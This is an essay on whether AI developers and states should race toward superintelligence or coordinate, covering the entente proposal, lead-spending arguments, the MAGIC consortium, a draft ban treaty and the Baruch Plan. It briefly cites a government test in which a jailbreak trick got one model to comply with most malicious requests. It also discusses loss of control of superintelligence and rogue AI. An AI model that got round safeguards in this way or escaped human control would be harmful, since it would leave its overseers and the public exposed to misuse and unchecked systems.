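In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes racing, describes a camp within AI safety that also thinks superintelligence is inevitable, so its members would rather their own company or country built it. Even if someone will eventually build it, the date is not fixed. OpenAI sped up its competitors by releasing ChatGPT, so a company that left the race might give everyone more time.

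Some evidence supports the claim that restraint lets less careful competitors win. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. In an American government test, one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and chose which figures to present. The difference may also be shrinking, since Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, later gave up some of its newest model's hacking ability to limit misuse.

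Defenders of racing also point to the dangers of endless competition. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that destruction has become steadily cheaper, from sticks to nuclear missiles, and that superintelligence would speed this up. He imagines diseases that spread silently and kill on command, at a price terrorists could afford. If many independent powers had such weapons, even a small risk each year would eventually add up to a large one.

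Aschenbrenner wants the winner to impose safety rules on everyone else, as the United States did when it offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb. Those rules kept most countries out of the nuclear competition but never ended it, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on building weapons for decades.

### A coalition of democracies

Amodei proposed the best-known version of the plan in 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, quickly build more powerful AI and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it (the "carrot"). As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same bargain. Amodei and the RAND Corporation call this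 strategy the "entente".

The members would remain separate states, so the coalition would be a singleton only if it could act as one and stop outsiders from catching up. A government outside the coalition might not care whether it counted as a singleton, since Amodei wanted adversaries to decide they would rather "not fight a superior foe".

In June 2026, Amodei set out the plan again in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips freely, defend one another, coordinate their safety rules and reject the use of AI for repression. Countries that were not natural allies could join if they met these standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. He also wanted governments to be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks in cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. But he still thought a country three years behind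 in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

The plan soon ran into trouble. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that one day after Amodei published his essay, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Amodei and Hassabis called for an American-led coalition at the G7 that month, and Canada supported them. But The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* noted that the Trump administration was willing to act alone against AI companies, and that France and the European Union had their own rules, which did not depend on American leadership. At the start of July, the European Union was still negotiating for access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

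The administration was therefore withholding models from its allies while letting Nvidia sell chips to its main rival, roughly the reverse of what Amodei proposed. A coalition might still work if governments tried it, but the plan depends on years of steady American policy, and its supporters have to allow for the possibility that governments won't try it.

Anthropic has also moved away from the idea of a decisive victory. In 2024 Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991". In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that the word "race" can give "the false impression that there is a finish line", and that democracies and authoritarian governments would go on competing for advantage. If that is right, winning would not end the competition, and advocates of racing could not justify its danger by promising lasting safety afterwards.

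### A lead large enough to spend

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of two years instead of two months "could easily make all the difference" to safety. During an intelligence explosion, the leader might need to pause for six months or use much of its computing power for alignment research, which he calls "cashing in" part of the lead. A country two years ahead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it probably wouldn't pause. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this reasoning, because a frontrunner with a larger lead can take more safety precautions without losing the race.

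Aschenbrenner does not expect a treaty to provide the same time. When the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating by building a few more would have gained little. If both had agreed to have none, a small secret programme could have given one side an enormous advantage. He thinks an AI treaty would carry the same risk as complete nuclear disarmament, because a lead of a few months might be decisive.

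The same assumption makes Aschenbrenner's own plan dangerous, and he admits that there would be a "big incentive" to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy pulled ahead. His answer is to offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. But the commitment problem would make that promise hard to believe, and China would not get the offer until it had almost lost.

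The long lead Aschenbrenner wanted has not appeared, as Kimi's short lag shows. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated the American lead over China at several months or more, and it thinks tighter controls could extend it to 12 to 24 months by 2028. It cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. This hardware advantage has so far produced only a modest lead in models, which Anthropic blames on Chinese companies using smuggled or rented chips and copying American models' answers. Aschenbrenner's 2024 warning that China could keep up by stealing American methods has held up better than his hope for a long lead.

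In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach similarly finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy have been more convincing than those about politics. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to treat AI as a matter of national survival and take over the leading laboratories. Instead, it has loosened export controls and left the laboratories in private hands.

Even a two-year American lead over China would not let any one American company pause for two years. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are at most months apart, and each would lose customers and prestige to the others if it paused alone. The leading country can slow down only if its government makes all its leading companies slow down together, or if they agree to do so. Defenders of racing think this kind of coordination is impossible between countries, but it should be easier within one country, where a government can enforce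 it.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter offered another way to give a careful leader more time. OpenAI was worried about AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

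The idea is sound if competitors believe the promise. A leader that knows its closest follower will stop has no reason to skimp on safety to stay ahead of that follower, whose researchers and computers would extend the leader's advantage over everyone else.

However, OpenAI would decide which rivals were careful enough to help. Its founders had distrusted DeepMind and one another, and the founders of Anthropic later left because they distrusted OpenAI. The trigger also suits a race with a clear leader. If competitors are a few months apart, then when a rival has an even chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI probably has similar chances and could still hope to win.

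OpenAI hasn't formally withdrawn the promise. In the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), OpenAI agreed that its new for-profit company would publish the charter, though this is a weaker duty than keeping the promise. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, lists the "stop-and-assist commitment" as surviving with the rest of the document. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026.

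The principles OpenAI released in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside, as Desmarais (2026) noticed in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Instead, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is vaguer than the charter, but it could apply even if OpenAI did not consider any rival especially trustworthy.

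Altman also argued against helping one project win. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" effect that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution is for no one to have the ring. He and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI, which once saw competition near the end of the race mainly as a danger, now sees competition partly as protection against a single winner.

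Anthropic's best model scored higher than OpenAI's in October 2026, and the two companies went on competing. OpenAI may not have broken its promise, because it may not have thought Anthropic was close enough to AGI or careful enough. But this shows how easily a company can leave such a promise on its website without ever having to act on it.

### Tegmark's reply

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) answered Amodei's proposal by distinguishing an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He argues that most alignment work has trained language models not to say harmful things but has not changed what they are disposed to do. He also predicts that if the West races, China almost certainly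 will too, and both will cut corners.

Because of Tan's cancellation effect, the danger of losing control doesn't by itself give a country reason to stay out of a race that its rival will run anyway. Tegmark's case is therefore strongest where one side's decision to race draws the other into the race or makes it less careful. A reader of his essay made the related point that the winning move is "agreement" rather than "not to play".

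There is little sign so far that the Chinese state has joined a race to superintelligence, so "virtually guarantees" was too strong. But the United States has not consistently followed Amodei's strategy, so the prediction remains largely untested.

Tegmark proposes instead that countries go "full steam ahead" with "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for particular goals, such as finding medicines or preventing car accidents. Each country would set safety standards for its own benefit, as it does for drugs and aircraft. Companies would have to show quantitatively that an AGI was safe before deploying it, and the rules would also cover the development of potentially uncontrollable systems. Regulators expect a nuclear reactor to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown each year, and Tegmark wants similar guarantees for AGI. Once the United States and China each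 had such rules, they would have reason to coordinate them and to press other countries to follow.

His proposal has the advantage of not requiring either country to trust the other at first. But it works only if both governments believe they could not control AGI. A government that trusted its own engineers might approve an AGI that others considered reckless. The boundary is also harder to draw than in 2024, because companies now use AI agents for much of their engineering, including work on the next generation of AI.

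Another reader thought the main disagreement was about whether losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule is more likely. He noted that Amodei puts the chance of disaster at 5 to 25 percent, and guessed that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acted to prevent it. People who agree about the game theory can therefore still disagree about racing, because racing could be reasonable given those estimates but not if loss of control is nearly certain.

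### An illustration: one race or a century of competition

A calculation shows how much the case for racing depends on these estimates. Suppose that ordinary competition between independent powers carries a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe every year, and that a race for a singleton carries a one-time 15 percent risk but is certain to end the competition if the world survives.

The chance of surviving *n* years of ordinary competition is 0.995 to the power *n*, which falls to 85 percent, the same as the chance of surviving the race, after about 32 years. Anyone who cares about a longer period should prefer the race. But competition for first place may make the race more dangerous. If it raises the risk to 40 percent, the race is as dangerous as about 102 years of ordinary competition.

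A race may also fail to produce a singleton. Suppose it succeeds with probability *q*, and otherwise competition continues as before. If *r* is the risk from the race, the chance of surviving it and the next 100 years is

(1 − *r*) × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.606),

where 0.606 is the chance of surviving a century of ordinary competition. The last row of the table also counts some singletons as catastrophes.

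| Chance of avoiding catastrophe over 100 years | No race | Race with 15% risk | Race with 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The race is certain to produce a singleton | 61% | 85% | 60% |
| The race has a 30% chance of producing one | 61% | 62% | 43% |
| As above, but one singleton in ten is as bad as a catastrophe | 61% | 59% | 42% |

With a 30 percent chance of success, the safer race (15 percent risk) is barely better than no race, and the more dangerous one (40 percent risk) is far worse. Racing compares better over a longer period, because the yearly risks of continued competition add up. At that chance of success, the safer race breaks even after about 92 years and the more dangerous one after about 233.

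The table understates how much the possibility of a bad singleton matters. If just one in ten singletons is as bad as a catastrophe, the 15 percent race loses its small advantage. A bad singleton could also last far longer than the century the table covers.

The yearly risk is unlikely to stay the same. If Aschenbrenner is right that weapons will become cheaper and more destructive, the risk will rise. At 2 percent a year, the total risk from competition would match that of the 15 percent race after 8 years and that of the 40 percent race after 25. But people might learn to manage the danger. If the risk started at 0.5 percent and fell by a fiftieth of its value every year, the total risk over all future time would be about 22 percent, so even endless competition would be less dangerous than the 40 percent race. A failed race could also leave the rivals better armed and more hostile. If that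 doubled the yearly risk to 1 percent, the 15 percent race would give only a 47 percent chance of surviving the century.

The calculation also leaves out agreed restraint. If rivals remained independent but an agreement halved the yearly risk, they would have a 78 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for 100 years. That is much better than either race with a 30 percent chance of success, though worse than a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe that was certain to succeed. The 78 percent figure assumes that the agreement lasts the full 100 years.

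None of these figures is a forecast, and nobody knows the yearly risk even roughly. The "no race" column also assumes that the whole world chooses not to race. A single company or country can't bring that about if the others will race anyway, which is why defenders of racing emphasize being a careful winner.

### Whether leaders spend their leads on safety

A careful winner makes the race safer only if it stops when it could go further ahead, and if the pause adds more to safety than the world lost while the winner was building its lead. Suppose everyone would reach superintelligence in six years at an ordinary pace, but a leader nearly reaches it in four and then pauses for one. Safety researchers get five years instead of six, but they spend the last one studying a nearly finished system. The plan is worthwhile only if they learn at least as much in that year as they would have in two ordinary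 years. They might, since many problems may not appear in weaker systems, but if the leader skipped the pause, they would just have two fewer years to work.

OpenAI's record as the leader is not encouraging. It seemed far ahead after releasing ChatGPT, but reportedly never gave its superintelligence safety team the computing power it had promised.

There is some evidence that OpenAI has become more cautious since then. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety, testified in the Musk trial that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) treats this as limited evidence that the non-profit is supervising the company. The testimony shows that somebody inside OpenAI can ask for a delay, but not how long the delays were or whether OpenAI was ahead at the time. Axios also reports that concerns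 within the US government forced OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages in June 2026.

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company using its lead to protect others. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners so they could find and fix security flaws before other developers had a similar model. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic gave up sales by limiting the release, and a company with a rival close behind might have felt unable to do the same.

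But a company can keep a model from the public and still use it to build the next one, which might even extend its lead. Delaying a release protects people from hackers and other misuse, but it does little to prevent the loss of control of a superintelligence, which could happen inside the laboratory before anything went on sale. The pause Aschenbrenner has in mind would have to stop the research itself, when continuing seemed most valuable. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra, which lasted weeks, is the closest any leading developer has publicly come to such a pause.

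## Seeking a singleton by agreement instead of by winning

Competitors race for a singleton because the winner would rule and the losers would have to obey. If they all had an equal share in the same singleton, none of them would gain by getting there first. The paradox may therefore come from rivals trying to create a singleton by winning, not from singletons as such. Bostrom's definition covers a singleton that everyone agrees to as well as one that somebody imposes. But rivals might not be able to reach such an agreement or keep it.

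### How much sharing would help

Suppose a superintelligence is worth 100 and a disaster is worth 0 to each of two rivals, and they agree beforehand that the loser will get a fixed share of the 100. The table applies the contest model and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's safety model to this agreement.

| Loser's share | Gap between winning and losing | Effort by each of two equal rivals | Enmity | Chance of disaster if the frontrunner's lead is 0.2 |
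|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 25 | 1 | 80% |
| 20% | 60 | 15 | 0.75 | 73% |
| 40% | 20 | 5 | 0.33 | 40% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Spending falls steadily as the loser's share rises, but safety hardly improves at first. A 20 percent share cuts spending by two-fifths but lowers the chance of disaster by only 7 percentage points. The danger disappears once the share reaches about 44 percent. A token share for the losers would therefore save money without making the race much safer.

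Rivals would also have to share control. Suppose 60 of the 100 is wealth and 40 is the power to decide what the superintelligence does. If they split the wealth equally but the winner keeps the power, the winner gets 70 and the loser 30, and the chance of disaster is still 65 percent.

### Why it helps to agree early

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that rivals should collaborate, and that they will find it easier to agree to share while nobody knows who will win. The prize would be so large that a modest share could give each rival most of what it wants, so a guaranteed share is better than a chance at everything.

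Suppose a competitor values a share of the prize at the square root of its size. If the whole prize is 100 units, it is worth 10 to the competitor, half of it is worth about 7.1, and an even chance of winning it all is worth only 5. Two evenly matched rivals would each accept any share above 25 percent, which leaves half the prize to bargain over. Once one of them is 90 percent likely to win, it will demand at least 81 percent, and the other would accept as little as 1 percent, which leaves only 18 percent to bargain over. The danger of racing gives both sides another reason to agree, but the frontrunner's terms get harsher as its lead grows.

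Bostrom wanted researchers and governments to begin with a "common good principle" rather than a treaty. Under this principle, anyone who develops superintelligence would do so only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Companies could also promise to give away any profits above some enormous level. They give up little by making such promises while the profits are hypothetical, so the promises are easy to obtain but also easy to abandon later.

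Tan would put a promise of this kind, known as a windfall clause, into a treaty. If *D* is what a catastrophe costs each of two states, *I* is the cost of deploying AGI and π is the chance that it is safe, the follower's share has to be at least

(1 − π)*D* / [*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*]

for neither state to deploy sooner than the two together would want. The required share never exceeds half, however large the catastrophe. Since nobody can measure *D* or π, Tan recommends erring on the generous side.

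Sharing works better when combined with the deposit that Tan wants developers to risk. In the earlier example, with *D* at 200, a state would rather deploy than follow once a safe AGI is worth 11.8, although the two states together should wait until it is worth 82.4. Promising the follower 30 percent raises the state's threshold from 11.8 to 29.4, and making the leader risk a deposit of 100 raises it by the same amount. Doing both raises it to 73.5.

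Tan's equations may also overstate how large the deposit must be. They assume the leader pays only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe, so the full deposit has to be twice *D*, or 400. If the leader forfeited the deposit whenever it deployed without a safety certificate, as Tan's text describes, 60 would be enough. Someone would still have to collect the money from the owner of the world's most powerful technology.

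The same problem affects any promise to share afterwards. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that states may have to rely on "soft" commitments to share benefits, because binding ones are probably not technically feasible. A joint project could partly avoid this problem, since no state would ever hold the superintelligence alone.

### A joint laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a joint project. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) point out in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that CERN's members control a technology by concentrating the equipment in one place. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France with 35 participating nations, is too expensive and complex for any one country to copy.

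AI is different, because several companies can already build the most advanced systems by themselves. A joint laboratory with no power over them would be one more competitor. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose that member states also prohibit any training run outside the joint laboratory that uses more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Cloud computing companies, which already track how much their customers use, would enforce the limit, and members would control exports of advanced chips. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) makes the same proposal and describes MAGIC as "the world's only artificial general intelligence project".

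Without rivals, the laboratory could work slowly. It would first try to match the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, using designs that it could prove safe. It would build something more capable only after that succeeded, and if the proof failed it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would be scientific tools shared with all members, such as systems for finding medicines.

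This proposal resembles Hassabis's hope for a single team, but it relies on treaties instead of persuasion. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge its drawbacks. A single secretive institution might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups would. If its methods for getting more out of small models leaked, outsiders could apply them to much larger ones. Member countries would also share control less equally than benefits, because most would have little access to the most advanced research for security reasons.

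### A ban until superintelligence is safe

Rivals could also agree that nobody will build superintelligence for now. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. In the statement, which appears in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories call for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

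Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, alongside Harry and Hinton. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later counted more than 50,000 signatures, including five from Nobel laureates. In polls that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64 percent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But agreement in a poll is weak evidence of what people would give up for such a ban, and the Statement leaves out how governments would enforce it.

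*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, think superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps two years before somebody else did. They therefore propose a worldwide ban, enforced by a coalition led by the United States and China.

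The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times that many operations. People could go on using existing AI, but nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

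The most controversial part is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after about 4.2 years a developer could match today's largest permitted model with a run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval. Governments would have to either keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring ordinary home computers or stop people from finding better methods.

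### Which designs would create a singleton

| Design | Who could build superintelligence | Would it create a singleton? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory without a ban | Anyone | No, unless it won the race |
| MAGIC | Only the joint laboratory | Possibly, if it built a superintelligence that its directors could control |
| Verified ban | Nobody, until it was safe | No, it would delay the question |

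MAGIC would not be a singleton at first, because its members would keep their own armies and taxes. But a laboratory with the only superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage over the states that founded it, and whoever directed the laboratory could then form a singleton.

The coalition behind a ban would control chips and some research everywhere, but little else, and it would still have to decide what to do after the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the ban could be a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously, which would be close to MAGIC. A ban could therefore be the first step towards an agreed singleton, but it would also give people time to decide against one.

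### Many institutions instead of one

Critch would rather avoid a single decisive actor. In what he calls a pivotal process, many institutions each make part of a change that would put the world on a safer path. He imagines a much more secure internet with a network of devices that could use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. Some companies and states might design the devices, others might build them, and each country would install them on its own territory.

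Critch thinks such a process would cause less alarm than one laboratory's plan to do everything, and it wouldn't change the whole world at once. If the institutions coordinated well enough to stop every dangerous AI, they would have one of a singleton's main powers without a ruler, somewhat like the followers of Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code.

A reader objected that more steps and more participants make a plan's flaws harder to find, and that delays would handicap careful projects most. The objection is weaker if the plan's parts can replace each other. If ten institutions each have an independent 90 percent chance of doing an essential job, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35 percent. An equally reliable backup for each job raises that chance to about 90 percent.

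Another reader thought a laboratory's intentions would hardly matter, because a well-aligned AGI would persuade its builders to drop a bad plan or adopt a necessary one. But rivals have to respond to those intentions before the AGI exists, when they cannot know whether it will give good advice.

### Secret projects and sudden exits

Every design has to prevent members from secretly building their own superintelligence. Suppose sole control is worth as much as the whole joint prize, and a member caught cheating gets nothing. A member with a half share would cheat only if its chance of escaping detection were above 50 percent, while one with a 20 percent share would cheat if that chance were above 20 percent. Generous sharing therefore makes verification easier, because inspectors don't have to be nearly perfect.

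Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification. They argue that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy, and that inspections have worked under those conditions before. Their argument was more convincing when they made it in 2024. AI agents now help build new models, so the same data centre might be used both to serve customers and to develop superintelligence.

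Scher and colleagues would combine several kinds of evidence, including chip sales, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblower reports. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips, at least at first. To enforce the research ban, governments would also interview the few thousand or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. A small secret group with a better method would be the hardest violator to find. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make any limit on chips temporary.

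A member could also leave openly, expel the inspectors and start a large training run soon afterwards, because the draft treaty allows data centres to keep running. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the AI they already use. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time in return for a treaty that governments are more likely to sign.

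Even perfect information could make a race more dangerous near its end. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both sides know that nobody is close to AGI. But once inspectors report that one side is close, the other may deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing, so that the side that is behind has less to lose.

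### Competing before the agreement

Rivals who expect to sign an agreement may race to improve its terms. In the square-root example, if two rivals equally split whatever is left to bargain over, each gets a total share equal to its chance of winning, so a rival with a 90 percent chance gets 90 percent. Spending more would then raise a rival's share of the agreement just as it raises its chance of winning in the contest model, so the prospect of an agreement would not reduce spending. An agreement could still reduce the danger, because the rivals would sign it before anyone deployed a superintelligence.

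The incentive disappears if the shares do not depend on who is ahead, which is another reason to settle the shares early. But a frontrunner has little reason to accept equal shares. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would make the United States give up its technological lead.

Rivals would also compete for control inside a joint project, because somebody must decide when a system is safe enough to make more capable and how to use it afterward. OpenAI's founders could not agree on who would control a company with a few dozen employees, and a laboratory run by the United States and China would begin with much less trust.

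### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed an agreement on atomic energy much like MAGIC. The idea came from a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The committee doubted that inspectors could reliably catch a country diverting material from its own nuclear plants, so it wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant run by a country would then be proof of cheating, whatever its stated purpose.

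Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, added that no country could use its United Nations veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and they would keep their vetoes.

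Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Soviet leaders also expected the United States and its allies to outvote them in the new authority. Under Gromyko's terms, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

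Neither side stopped work on atomic weapons during the talks. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, within six weeks of Baruch's speech, and the Soviet Union continued its crash programme to build its own. At the end of the year, ten members of the UN commission voted for the plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Security Council never adopted it.

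Better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a Soviet bomb ten months before Baruch presented it, and he may have wanted one whatever the Americans offered. The plan's failure is therefore good evidence that a determined laggard sees a frontrunner's offer to share control as a trap, but weaker evidence that no such agreement could work.

The order of steps should be easier to settle for superintelligence, because nobody has built it yet. The United States and China could stop at the same time without leaving either with the weapon. The draft treaty also avoids the voting problem by making the two countries the first members of its executive council. But if each has to consent to the council's decisions, the council cannot punish either of them, and the agreement ultimately depends on what each could do to the other. Verification is probably harder than in 1946, because improving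 an algorithm doesn't require a mine or factory that inspectors could visit.

### Where the United States and China stand

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted a ban or a joint project. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues listed the Trump administration among the opponents of AI regulation who fear that competitors might get ahead. Rendall and colleagues also regard bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as an important first step, which suggests that the two countries are far from negotiating over who would control a superintelligence.

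Scher and colleagues would therefore build up to their treaty in stages, beginning with openness about each side's projects and other confidence-building measures. *Against racing to AGI* argues that cooperation could bring most of the benefits that states hope to gain by racing, at much lower risk. If so, states should be willing to take the early steps out of self-interest.

Countries could share methods for controlling AI without a treaty. Rendall and colleagues think they should, since none of them would benefit if a rival lost control of a superintelligence. The United States had a similar reason to tell the Soviet Union about permissive action links during the Cold War. These devices make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The comparison is imperfect, because both countries already had nuclear weapons, whereas a method that makes superintelligence look safer could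 persuade a hesitant rival to build one.
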